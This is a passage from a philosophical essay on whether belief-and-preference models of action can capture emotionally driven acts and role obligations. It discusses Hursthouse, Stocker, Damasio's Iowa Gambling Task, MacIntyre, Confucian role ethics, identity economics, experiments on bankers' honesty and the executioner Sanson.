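If Tappolet is right, an emotion is more like an appearance than a belief, so a person can fear something without believing it is dangerous. A passenger's fear of flying may keep her at home even though she believes the plane is safe and wants to reach her destination. A model containing only beliefs and preferences has no obvious place for this fear.

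In James's theory, an emotion comes after bodily reactions such as trembling, so it can't explain them. John Dewey complained that, if this were true, anger would never cause a blow. In *Do Emotions Cause Actions?*, Scarantino rejects this argument from timing. But someone who accepts the argument could explain acts without the emotions that follow them, and include emotions in a model of beliefs and preferences only as pleasant or unpleasant experiences that people want to have or avoid.

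Some psychologists and philosophers instead identify emotions by what they move people to do. Nico Frijda held that an emotion is a readiness to act in a certain way, such as by avoiding or attacking something, and that this readiness interrupts whatever else the person is doing. If he was right, emotions and desires are rival explanations of action.

### Hursthouse's argument

Rosalind Hursthouse argued in "Arational Actions" (1991) that people do some things intentionally, out of emotion, and for no further purpose. They ruffle a child's hair out of affection, jump for joy, kick doors in anger or cover their faces in shame when alone in the dark. In one of her cases, Jane gouges out the eyes in a photograph of Joan, whom she hates. In another, a man rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief.

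Her argument goes roughly as follows.

1. On the standard account, an intentional action is always explained by a desire and a belief that acting in this way will help to satisfy it.
2. Actions such as Jane's are intentional.
3. People who act like this usually have no belief that what they are doing is a means to something they want.
4. They would not have acted if they had not been in the grip of an emotion.
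5. So the standard account is false, and being in the grip of an emotion explains these actions as well as anything else does.

Hursthouse accepts that Jane wants to hurt Joan and believes that the photograph is of Joan. But this desire and belief don't fit together as the standard account requires. They would if Jane also believed that damaging the photograph would hurt Joan, but it would be absurd to suppose that she does. Hursthouse also considers whether Jane wants to express her hatred, or to get some pleasure from it, and thinks that this is only occasionally true.

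Premise 2 is hard to deny in most of these cases. Jane knows what she is doing and would probably stop if somebody walked in. *The Problem of Expressive Action* (Bennett 2021) also points out that we hold people responsible for what they do in anger, which would be strange if we thought they were only having a kind of seizure.

Michael Smith, who defended the Humean theory of motivation, rejects premise 3. He thinks the widower has a desire to roll around in his wife's clothes and a belief that he can do so by moving as he is moving. The belief is odd because the means and the end are the same. Smith admits that this explains very little until we add that the man is grieving. Grief explains where the desire came from, because it disposes people to want things that remind them of the dead.

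This saves the standard account but makes its explanations less informative. Anyone who does anything intentionally has some idea of what she is doing, so Smith can find a suitable belief for every action. We understand what Davidson's man saw in flipping a switch once we know he wanted the light on, but knowing that the widower wants to roll in the clothes doesn't help us understand what he sees in doing so. Hursthouse can therefore accept that the widower has the belief Smith attributes to him and still keep most of her conclusion, that grief is what makes his action intelligible.

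Peter Goldie tried to supply what Smith's account lacks. He thought it immediately understandable that Jane, who hates Joan, would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but much less so that she would want to scratch a photograph of her. In his view, Jane doesn't try to attack Joan, because civilized people don't do such things. Instead she *wishes* to, which for Goldie means that she desires it and imagines the desire satisfied, with the photograph standing in for Joan.

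Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, point out that Jane could imagine the whole attack while sitting quietly. Her wish doesn't explain why she picks up the photograph unless we add a desire to damage it, which returns us to Smith's explanation. Goldie conceded that his account doesn't cover someone who kicks a table in anger, because the table doesn't stand for anything. He thought Hursthouse was probably right about such cases.

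Bennett rejects premise 3 in a different way. His example is Achilles, who drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy because Hector killed Patroclus, whom Achilles loved. We can be horrified by this and still understand why it might have seemed the thing to do. Bennett concludes that Achilles acts for a reason, which is to do justice to what has happened through an act powerful enough to express it. Bennett calls such reasons expressive, and thinks they can give an action a point even when it isn't a means to a further end. His account works well for Achilles and the widower. It is less convincing for someone who kicks a door after stubbing his toe on it, since he would be embarrassed by the suggestion that he was doing justice to the situation.

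### Can emotions explain actions by themselves?

Even if Hursthouse is right that the standard account fails, "she was in the grip of hatred" explains little. Sabine Döring tries to improve on it in *Seeing What to Do*, where she argues that emotions are affective perceptions, which can both move people to act and make sense of what they do. In an earlier paper, she distinguished fear from grief. Fear presents something as dangerous, and so gives the frightened person the aim of avoiding it. Grief presents a death as a loss, but nothing a widower does could undo it, so his grief gives him no aim. He acts simply because of how the grief feels.

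Scarantino and Nielsen object that many feelings, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan in your hair, don't move anyone to act. Döring needs to explain why the feeling of grief is different.

They also argue against Smith by imagining another widower, who has a fetish for his late wife's clothes and rolls in them without grief. He has the same desire and belief as the grieving man, so the desire and belief can't be what makes the grieving man's action emotional. This is true, but Smith could accept it. Two people can similarly drive to work for the same reason although only one of them is in a panic. Smith meant the desire and belief to explain why rolling in the clothes is an action, and the grief to explain why it is emotional.

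Another of their examples, from Craig DeLancey, is harder for Smith to explain. A father shoots a vicious dog that attacked his daughter and goes on shooting long after it is obviously dead. If he wanted to kill the dog and believed that shooting would kill it, he should have stopped once it was dead. Smith could say that the father really wanted to shoot the dog, or to go on shooting it. But our only evidence for that desire is that he went on shooting. We met the same difficulty when we tried to explain why the nurse left by changing the numbers in her table.

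Scarantino and Nielsen's own theory builds on Frijda's. Each emotion gives a person a goal, such as closeness in the case of love, and gives it priority over her other goals before she deliberates. She then has some control over whether and how to pursue it. Scarantino and Nielsen explain Hursthouse's cases in several ways.

| Action | Goal of the emotion | Scarantino and Nielsen's explanation |
|---|---|---|
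| Ruffling a loved one's hair | Closeness | It achieves the goal |
| Covering one's face in the dark | Hiding oneself | The urge continues after the goal is achieved |
| Jumping for joy | Engaging with the world | It invites other people to join in |
| Gouging a rival's photograph | Hurting the rival | It achieves the goal symbolically |
| Rolling in a dead wife's clothes | Closeness to her | It achieves the goal symbolically |
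| Kicking a door | Removing whoever is to blame | It is unrelated to the goal, which is blocked |

Scarantino and Nielsen take the idea behind the last three rows from the study of animal behavior. When a female stickleback doesn't respond to a male, he starts to ventilate his nest. Biologists call this displacement, and it tends to happen when an animal can't do what it is motivated to do or has conflicting motives. Similarly, an employee who is upset by a call from his boss kicks the door because the boss isn't there to hit. Biologists disagree about what causes displacement, and Scarantino and Nielsen leave the question open.

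For most entries in the table, their theory is closer to the Humean one than they suggest. Smith counts any state that makes a person pursue a goal as a desire, and a tendency to seek closeness looks like one. They reply that an emotion supplies its goal automatically, but thirst does too, and thirst is a desire. Kicking the door, the least dramatic of Hursthouse's examples, is different because it serves no goal that anger supplies, so it is probably the best evidence for her conclusion.

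None of this shows that acting from emotion is good. We would be better off without kicking doors, and a more patient or better rested person would do it less. But most of us would not think it better for the widower to stop wanting his wife back as soon as he had confirmed that she was dead, even though some philosophers have argued that grief is irrational because it involves wanting the dead person back while believing that this is impossible.

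### The hospital visitor

In 1976, Michael Stocker gave the example of a hospital visitor who does everything right. You are recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, and a man you know comes across town to cheer you up. When you tell him how kind he is, he protests that he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he couldn't think of anyone who needed cheering up more, and not because you are friends.

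Most people would be disappointed. Stocker concluded that a moral theory is flawed if people can't be moved by its reasons without losing goods such as friendship. Bernard Williams made a related complaint about a husband who has "one thought too many" before he rescues his wife.

It is harder to say exactly what you are missing, because the dutiful visitor could behave just as a friend would. If he thinks he has a special duty to you and so ranks your recovery above other people's, he will visit as often as a friend, stay as long, and still come to see you when a lonelier patient turns up in the next ward. He would also make the same choice as a friend in every other situation we can think of.

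The visitor may still not be glad to see you. Helm argues that caring about something involves a pattern of emotions about it. If you are afraid for a friend when she is ill, you should also be relieved when she gets better and sad if she gets worse. The visitor has the preferences but lacks this pattern of emotions. When he hears that you are out of danger, he notes that his duty is lighter. He doesn't miss you when he is away, and when he is with you, he cares about whether he is doing what he ought. So he lacks a friend's feelings about you, and he isn't visiting for your sake, as a friend would.

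A defender of the belief-preference model can partly answer this by giving the *patient* a preference about the visitor's motives, so that he ranks a visit from a friend above an identical visit from someone doing his duty. This ranking shows that the difference matters to the patient, but not what the difference is. To explain that, the theorist has to describe the visitor's feelings and reasons, which can't be determined from the visitor's choices or ranking of outcomes.

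The defender could also suppose that the visitor has all the missing feelings and comes because of them. But then he would be a friend, and Stocker's objection would not apply to him.

### What to leave out

De Sousa gives emotions a different role. Anyone making a decision knows far more than she can think about. When an alarm sounds on the ward, the nurse knows which patient it is for, where the equipment is, what the weather is like and how many tiles there are between her and the door. Most of this is irrelevant, but if she had to check each fact for relevance before ignoring it, she would never reach the patient. Logic doesn't help, because she can use it to work out what follows from the facts but not which facts to start with. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

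De Sousa argues that emotions control what is salient. When someone meets a bear on a path, fear fixes her attention on the bear, what its movements mean and how to escape, so she doesn't have to decide to ignore the wildflowers. De Sousa thinks we learn these patterns of attention as small children, from typical situations and the normal responses to them, and later refine them through stories and art. Someone who learned to fear clowns as a child may need to relearn how to respond to them as an adult.

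This argument has a gap, because the hiker's fear can direct her attention only after something in her has picked out the bear as a threat. Fear therefore can't explain how she found the first relevant fact, though it may explain why she doesn't waste time on many others. Fear can also narrow attention too much. A man in a burning house may be so frightened that he doesn't hear the fireman's directions and runs through the nearest door, forgetting that it leads to a dead end.

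Emotions aren't the only way to narrow down what to consider. A nurse on a ward can follow a checklist, which may work better than fear. But someone has to write the checklist in advance, so emotions are most useful in situations that no checklist covers.

If de Sousa is right, emotions help us because our attention is limited. Jones, in *Quick and Smart?* (2006), describes a consensus that an infinite mind without a body might manage perfectly well without emotions, but that creatures like us need them to respond to our reasons in a risky world with poor information. Our limits can't be the only reason emotions matter, because the hospital patient would not want his friend's affection any less if the friend had an infinite mind.

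### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a mechanism for something like what de Sousa describes. On his "somatic marker" hypothesis, the body's emotional responses to past results mark some options as good or bad, so that we don't have to think through all of them. He based it partly on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They could reason well in conversation but struggled with decisions as simple as choosing a date for their next appointment.

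Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published the best-known test in 1997. They gave ten healthy people and six patients with this kind of brain damage $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card won the player money, but some also carried a penalty.

| Decks | Win per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
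| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

The players didn't know any of this, or that the game would end after 100 cards. The researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice, as a sign of emotional arousal. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask what the players thought was going on.

The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more before choosing from them, while they still could not say that anything was wrong. By about card 50 they all had a hunch that A and B were riskier. Seven of the ten eventually explained why, and the other three chose well anyway. None of the patients showed the early sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

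Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious emotional signals had guided the healthy players before conscious knowledge did. If so, people can choose well for a while without the beliefs that would justify their choices.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They suspected that the original study's open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. They ran the game again with healthy players and asked detailed questions, including how good each deck was and what it would pay on average. Players' reports identified the better decks more reliably than their choices did. When players chose well, they nearly always knew enough about the payoffs to explain the choice. Ordinary beliefs about the decks and a preference for winning would then be enough to account for their good choices.

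Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious, and that the patients' choices still needed explaining, since three of them knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Those three look rather like akratic people. But Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a simpler explanation the same year, which was that the patients may have had trouble unlearning a first impression. In the original game, the bad decks look better at first because their large penalties come only after several large wins. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with similar brain damage did as well as healthy people.

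According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, researchers still disagree about whether the evidence supports Damasio. The task is poor evidence that emotions guide people before they know the facts. The more modest claim, that people choose worse when they know the facts but feel nothing about them, could still be true, but three patients are too few to settle it.

### Partial feelings and educated ones

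In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, in the sense of feeling what other people feel, makes us worse at deciding how to help them. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to feel it more for people who are near us, attractive or like ourselves. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.

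Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more. Participants who had first tried to imagine how she felt were much more likely to move her up. Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, caring about people and wanting them to do well without trying to feel their pain.

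Virtue ethicists can agree about Sheri. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics explains that when we call someone compassionate "to a fault", we usually mean they have what Aristotle called "natural virtue", which is good-heartedness without practical wisdom. A naturally compassionate person may hide a painful truth from someone who badly needs to know it, which a wise person wouldn't do. A wise person would also feel something for the other children on Sheri's list, whom she has never met, and this would affect what she does for Sheri.

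If "educated emotions" just means emotions that never mislead us, this reply is true by definition. To be more than that, it needs evidence that people can educate their feelings, and the evidence is mixed. Anger that depends on a belief about Tom usually disappears with the belief. But someone with a phobia may back away from a picture of a snake even though she knows it is only a picture, and many people remain just as afraid of flying after years of reassuring statistics. If sympathy for whoever is in front of us is more like a phobia than like anger at Tom, people with practical wisdom may only be able to hold it in check. That would be continence about compassion, which is roughly what Chappell recommends.

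Bloom and the virtue ethicists also disagree less than his title suggests. Rational compassion is itself a way of caring about people, and he doesn't want a nurse to be indifferent to her patients. A nurse who felt every patient's pain as her own would soon be too exhausted to be much help, but one who felt no concern for them might do everything on her list without wondering why a patient had gone quiet.

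## Social roles as sources of reasons

A social role is a position that other people recognize, such as nurse, daughter or bus driver, with shared expectations about what the person in it may and must do. Mallon (2016), in *Social roles and reification*, includes rights, privileges, duties and restraints among the things people widely understand about such positions. Roles seem to give people reasons that don't depend on what they want or feel, and that someone standing next to them may not have. For example, a nurse's role can give her a reason to go home once the night staff have taken over her patient, even if she cares a great deal about him.

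### Chosen and unchosen roles

Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) is the usual starting point. It defines a role obligation, in a passage quoted by A. John Simmons, as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the obligation's force "flows from the role".

Some of what people ought to do for each other falls outside this definition. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau imagines a teacher leading her student to the exit during a library fire. The teacher may think of this as helping a student, but she would have to help a stranger too, so her duty doesn't come from her role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls duties that we owe to people simply as people natural duties. Garcia, in *Morals, Roles and Reasons for Action*, treats the moral "ought" itself as relative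 to roles, but the fire example suggests that roles can't account for all of morality.

Hardimon separates contractual roles, such as being a doctor, from noncontractual ones, such as being a daughter. He thinks a role can bind someone who never chose it if it is "reflectively acceptable", which means roughly that she would accept it if she thought it over. He therefore rejects what he calls the standard view, on which a doctor's obligations are easy to explain because she agreed to them, while a daughter's are extremely problematic if they exist at all.

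Simmons replies that an institution can't make its own rules binding. The reason to follow them has to come from outside it, for example from justice, gratitude or consent. Accepting a role may not be enough, since a woman raised to be a servant might reflect on her position and accept it using ideas that the same upbringing gave her. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles*, however, argues that people who identify with a role find meaning and exercise self-determination by doing its duties, and so have a weighty reason to do them. This may well be true, but then the devoted servant of a cruel master has that reason too. A daughter who feels nothing for her role lacks it, even though unchosen obligations are supposed to bind people like her.

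Moreau thinks philosophers have made unchosen roles look too easy by modelling them on friendship, since friends can largely decide what they will do for each other. Filial piety in Chinese families has traditionally required even adult children to obey their parents on all important matters while the parents live. North Americans often expect much less of adult children, and tend to explain the obligations they do expect by love, as if an elderly mother were a friend. Moreau also points out that people can't deny the core obligations of a role while claiming to hold it. When King Lear refuses Cordelia her share of the kingdom, he says that he has no such daughter, rather than that he is still her father but owes her nothing.

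It can also be unclear who holds an unchosen role. Fenton (2017), in *Who counts as a parent for the purposes of filial obligations?*, argues that parents are the people who fill the parental role, whatever their biological ties. A child can therefore have more than two parents and owe something to each.

### The sea-captain and the torturer

Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from facts alone. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre answers with an example from the logician A. N. Prior. From "He is a sea-captain", we can validly infer "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do". MacIntyre explains that "sea-captain" is a functional concept, like "watch" and "farmer". We understand what a watch is partly by knowing what watches are for, so if a watch keeps terrible time, it follows that it is a bad watch.

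He thinks people once understood "human being" in this way too. In the Aristotelian tradition, as he describes it, being human meant filling a set of roles, such as family member, citizen and soldier, each with its own purpose. Modern philosophers began instead with an individual who exists before and apart from any role, and then found that they could no longer derive conclusions about how people should live from facts about people. The belief-preference model also begins with such an individual.

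"He is a torturer, so he ought to do whatever a torturer ought to do" is as valid as Prior's inference about the captain. If "ought" is a moral word, the conclusion is harmless, because perhaps a torturer ought to resign. But then the captain can't learn what to do from Prior's conclusion until he knows what captains morally ought to do. If "ought" instead refers to the standards of the job, a torturer ought to break his prisoners quickly, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to. A functional concept supplies a standard for judging someone *as* a captain or *as* a torturer, but it can't show that he should care about meeting that standard.

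Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, makes a related objection to the watch example. If the premise already includes what watches are for, it isn't purely factual, so the argument doesn't derive a value from facts alone. Vallicella also notes that Aristotle thought human beings have a function by nature, whatever roles they hold. The sea-captain example doesn't support this stronger claim.

MacIntyre has a better answer to the torturer in his account of practices. *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) presents this account as part of a general theory of virtues, goods, practices and institutions. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, and with goods that people can get only by taking part and trying to meet those standards. Chess and farming are practices, but planting turnips isn't. MacIntyre imagines paying a child in candy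 to play chess, with extra candy if she wins. While she plays only for the candy, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. If she comes to value the particular kind of analysis and imagination that chess demands, she has nothing to gain by cheating, because she can't get those goods that way.

The candy a child is given for playing chess is an external good, which she could get in other ways. People compete for external goods such as money and status, whereas an internal good, such as a new idea in chess, enriches everyone who plays. MacIntyre first defines a virtue as a quality that people need to achieve the internal goods of practices. A nurse who works only for her wages could write "checked" on a chart without going near the patient. To a nurse who cares about nursing well, that would be as pointless as cheating is to someone who cares about playing chess well. MacIntyre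 adds that practices need institutions, such as hospitals, which deal in money and status and can corrupt the practices they support.

MacIntyre doesn't believe that torture is a practice, but he accepts that some practices may be evil, so he also requires a virtue to contribute to the good of a whole life and to a living tradition. This rules out the torturer, but it means that the torturer's role alone could never settle what he should do.

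### Fathers, sons, rulers and ministers

Confucius also treated the names of roles as standards. In the *Analects*, Duke Jing of Qi asks him about government, and Confucius says that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. The duke agrees that otherwise he might have grain and never get to eat it. In Chinese each phrase is one word repeated, so a man who holds the position of father still has to live up to the word.

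These obligations are mutual. A ruler should treat his ministers with ritual propriety, and they should serve him loyally. A son who thinks his parents are wrong may gently object, but should stay respectful if they ignore him. Mencius, Confucius's most famous successor, went further. When a king asked him whether a minister could kill his ruler, as King Wu had killed the tyrant Zhou, Mencius replied that he had heard of the punishment of an outcast called Zhou, but not of the murder of a ruler. He thought Zhou had behaved so badly that he no longer counted as a ruler.

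Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont argue that Confucian ethics is role ethics, not a Chinese version of virtue ethics. They say Western virtue ethicists start with an individual and ask which traits she should have, while for Confucius a person consists of the roles she lives. Without her roles as daughter, neighbor and teacher, nobody would be left to have traits. But Bryan Van Norden, May Sim and others read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, because he describes dispositions such as humaneness (*ren*) that a person has to cultivate, much as Aristotle describes courage.

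Both sides can find support in the *Analects*. One of Confucius's disciples calls being a good son and younger brother the root of humaneness, which suits Ames and Rosemont. But when another disciple asks about humaneness, Confucius tells him to be respectful at home, careful in his work and loyal to other people, and not to give this up even if he goes to live among foreign tribes. The disciple would leave most of his roles behind, so it seems he could take humaneness with him.

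A person made up of roles might also find it hard to criticize them. Ames and Rosemont can reply that people usually criticize one role from inside another, as when a mother sees that her job is harming her children. This is often true, but the reply works less well for someone whose roles all support each other, such as a young wife whose husband, parents and in-laws agree about what she owes them. If she sees that they are all wrong, she needs some idea of how people should treat each other that doesn't come from any of those roles.

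### Good professionals

In *Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles* (2001), Justin Oakley and Dean Cocking argue that a good professional has a "regulative ideal", an idea of excellence she has absorbed so thoroughly that it guides her without her having to think of it. A doctor's ideal includes serving her patients' health, so she does her job well when she asks a stranger blunt questions about his drinking, though the same questions would be rude at a party. They add that a role can shape what a good person should do in this way only if the profession serves an important human good, as medicine serves health and law serves justice. A guild of torturers would not be a good profession, even if it had training and high standards.

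A worthy goal doesn't guarantee decent conduct, since a medical researcher might deceive patients to cure a disease. Christine Swanton's account handles this case more easily. She holds that general virtues such as honesty and generosity are too indefinite to guide anyone in detail, and that roles help to specify them. For example, a manager who gives away shareholders' money probably isn't being generous, though she may be if the money is her own. Because role virtues are particular forms of general ones, the researcher can't call his deceit a professional virtue, as it isn't a form of honesty.

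The form of honesty expected of lawyers already permits them to keep a client's guilt secret, and a lawyer could try to stretch it to permit lying to the court. Swanton's account therefore needs the general virtue of honesty to have enough content of its own to show when a role has stretched it too far.

### Dividing the work

Roles also save people a great deal of thought. A nurse with six patients doesn't have to work out every evening who in the hospital needs her most, and her patients know whom to call. This seems to help people cope with limited time and information, but roles would be useful even to people who could calculate perfectly.

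Suppose two nurses care equally about the same patient, and he isn't the particular responsibility of either. As before, checking on him has a utility of −2, and if nobody checks, the expected utility is −5. One check is enough. Each nurse would like the other to do it, but would rather do it herself than have nobody do it. If they can't talk and nothing distinguishes one from the other, neither can be sure what the other will do. Let *q* be the chance that the other nurse leaves. Checking and leaving are equally good when

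−2 = −5q

so *q* is 0.4. If each nurse leaves with that probability, neither can do better by changing her own policy. But both will leave 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and 36% of the time both will check, which wastes somebody's effort. If the ward manager makes him one nurse's patient, that nurse checks every time and the other goes home.

The nurses know every figure and make no mistakes, so more computing power would not help them. They could avoid the problem by talking, but they would be agreeing on whose job it is.

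A defender of the belief-preference model can accept all this. On this view, the role matters because it helps each nurse predict what the other will probably do. This explains why the day nurse should stay if the night nurse calls in sick. It doesn't fully explain the night nurse's position, because she is still responsible for the patient even if a colleague will probably look in. If nobody checks on him, she has to answer to his family and to the colleagues who help her maintain her standards.

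In *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen contrasted two ways of making decisions. Someone who follows a logic of consequences asks what her options are, what she values and what each option would lead to. Someone who follows a logic of appropriateness asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is and what a person like her does in a situation like this. The answer isn't always automatic. For example, a nurse who disagrees with a doctor's instructions may have to think hard about what a nurse should do.

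Like virtue ethics, the logic of appropriateness starts from a reading of the situation. But "appropriate" can just mean customary, so a clerk in a corrupt office can ask himself the same questions and conclude that he should take the bribe. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people act by completing familiar patterns of conduct instead of by maximizing a reward.

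### Identity in a utility function

Economists have tried to put roles into the belief-preference model directly. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, propose that the utility of a person *j* is

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

where aⱼ is what she does, a₋ⱼ is what other people do, and Iⱼ is her identity, or self-image. Her identity is in turn

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P)

Here cⱼ is the way she sorts herself and others into social categories, εⱼ is her own characteristics, and P is the prescriptions for how people in each category should look and behave. In the simplest case, she takes the categories, the prescriptions and other people's actions as given, and does whatever gives her the most utility.

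Economists had often assumed that people obey social norms to avoid punishment. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, a person who breaks a prescription also thinks less of herself, even if nobody finds out. This can explain why graduates donate to their own university when their money would do more good elsewhere. Other people's conduct can affect someone's identity too. Akerlof and Kranton describe a woman who handled coal in a power plant. Her male coworkers tossed her back and forth and tried to push her onto the conveyor belt, supposedly as a joke. Akerlof and Kranton's explanation is that men behave this way to defend a sense of masculinity that a woman in a "man's" job seems to threaten. In a telephone survey about a similar case, 84% of respondents thought this explanation at least somewhat likely.

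The model can also represent one explanation of why the nurse went home. Suppose checking on the patient has a utility of −6 because she is exhausted, and leaving has a utility of −5. If she also incurs an identity loss of 3 for neglecting her own patient, the utility of leaving falls to −8, so she checks. Once the night staff take over, he is no longer her patient, so the loss disappears and she leaves. Her choice changes because her role does, even though the risk to him is the same in both cases.

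The model is less good at capturing her reason. If the 3 stands for avoiding the feeling of being a bad nurse, and a harmless pill would stop that feeling, she should take the pill and go home. A good nurse would find this absurd, because she wants to look after her patient, not her self-image. Akerlof and Kranton could reply that they make no claim about what she has in mind, since they say people may be unaware of their motives. But then the model predicts what she does without explaining why it seems worth doing to her. In *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012), Daniel Little agrees that economists need to take identities and commitments seriously, but doubts that adding identity "utilities" to a larger function is an adequate way to do it.

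The model also has no standard for judging the prescriptions. The men at the power plant and the conscientious nurse both protect their identities by doing what their categories prescribe. Kranton's later restatement, *Identity economics 2016* (2016), describes identities as primary motivations for choice, but a motivation can be powerful without being a good reason.

### Reminding bankers of their jobs

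If people have several identities, reminding them of one should move their conduct towards its norms. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. About half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, while the others answered questions about things like how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private, knowing in advance whether heads or tails would win, and reported the results online. Each winning toss could earn about $20. To imitate competition at work, the researchers paid only those whose reported winnings were at least as high as those of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study.

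Nobody could tell whether an individual had cheated, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. Bankers who had first answered questions about topics such as television reported 51.6%. Those who had been reminded of their work reported 58.2%, a significant difference (p = 0.033). If nobody cheated to their own disadvantage, the reminded group reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect when they reminded 133 people in other industries of their jobs, or when they asked 222 students about banking. They concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty.

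Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accept the data but dispute the conclusion. The bankers who were reminded of their jobs might have been conforming to their reputation for dishonesty. Members of the public expected bankers to report winning 64% of the time, and thought they would cheat more than prison inmates. The questions about leisure might also have made the other bankers unusually honest, since students in the equivalent group reported winning 57.9% of the time.

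*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the task with 1,282 people, including 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. It found some dishonesty among the bankers, but reminding them of their work didn't significantly increase it. Among Asia Pacific bankers who didn't know of the earlier research, the reminded group reported 5.3 wins out of ten on average and the others 5.2.

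The reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. Rahwan and colleagues checked it by asking people to complete words, and 47 of the 71 reminded bankers completed a fragment ending in "ock" as "clock", while only two wrote "stock". But in the Asia Pacific sample, reminded bankers thought of more banking words than the others, so the reminder seems to have worked there without making them much less honest. That result is the best evidence against a general effect. It doesn't show that the original bank was unusual, because banks with something to hide had good reason not to take part. The researchers had approached 27 institutions, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, only two commercial banks agreed.

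A similar experiment with prisoners shows how little we can learn about obligations from such results. In *Criminal Identity Salience and Rule Violation*, Cohn and other colleagues report that inmates claimed heads on 60% of their tosses, and on 66% when the researchers had made their criminal identity more salient. Nobody thinks criminals have a role obligation to cheat, so an identity can change what people do without giving them a reason to do it.

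### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson was the executioner of Paris before and during the French Revolution. He beheaded Louis XVI and later many of the revolutionaries. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum imagines how Sanson might have defended himself. In this defense, Sanson says that he is a professional, that other people decide who is guilty, and that the city needs an executioner who will serve whoever governs it. He argues that we don't blame a lawyer for what her client did, so we shouldn't blame him either.

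Applbaum finds the comparison disturbing because lawyers do defend themselves in this way. A lawyer who misleads a jury may say that she isn't deceiving anyone, only representing her client. But an act that represents a client can also deceive a jury. In Davidson's example, a man illuminates a room and alerts a prowler by flipping one switch. Likewise, Sanson killed innocent people by carrying out their sentences.

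Sanson has a point about the division of labor. No court could function if every jailer and bailiff retried each case before acting on it. But his deference is reasonable only while he has grounds to trust the court. In June 1794, a new law denied defence counsel to defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal and made death the tribunal's only penalty. After that, "the court has decided" was a much weaker reason to carry out a sentence.

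Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, distinguishes three ways a role might change what its holder may do. It might simply add reasons, which she weighs against all her others. It might shield her from ordinary morality by giving her a separate moral code, which is what Sanson needs. Or it might work as a filter, the model Russell defends, which would let a judge ignore how much she likes the defendant but not that he is innocent.

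A role can also be unjust to the person who holds it. Suppose a family expects a daughter to give up her career to look after her father, and expects nothing from her brothers. Moreau holds that a genuine moral obligation has to be consistent with respect for everyone, including the person it binds, which suggests that the daughter has no obligation. But Moreau also thinks that unjust institutions can sometimes create real obligations, which other considerations may outweigh. An outweighed obligation can still affect what the person should do or feel. The daughter may be right to leave, and still owe her father an explanation and some help in finding other care. Moreau says she isn't sure how to rule out obligations that treat someone's life as less valuable without also ruling out those that rightly demand a great sacrifice.

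Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, suggests that a role can give people who hold it a reason to change what others demand of them. Her example is a financial advisor who can pass his probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. Because he is their advisor, he ought to try to change that requirement. Confucius's ministers had a similar duty to tell the ruler when he was wrong. A junior advisor may not be able to change much, but he can at least appeal to what financial advice is for. Sanson could hardly have reformed the Tribunal as an executioner, and by the summer of 1794 he should have resigned.

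## Whether preferences over world-states can represent all this

By the summer of 1794, Sanson could have told himself that resigning was pointless, since the Tribunal would find another executioner and the same people would die. If he cared only about who lived and who died, he would have been right. But he could also have cared about who did the killing, and preferred a world in which another man beheaded the innocent to one in which he did it himself.

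In the strict sense, preferences over world-states don't depend on who brings an outcome about or how. Defenders of the belief-preference model can drop that restriction. If they describe outcomes in enough detail, including who acts and from what motive, any pattern of choice will fit some ranking. Akerlof and Kranton did something similar when they put identity into the utility function.

### Turning a moral theory into a ranking

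Moral philosophers call this move consequentializing. James Dreier described it in 1993, and Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that it works for every plausible theory.

1. Take whatever the theory says makes acts right or wrong.
2. Insist that these same considerations determine how outcomes rank.
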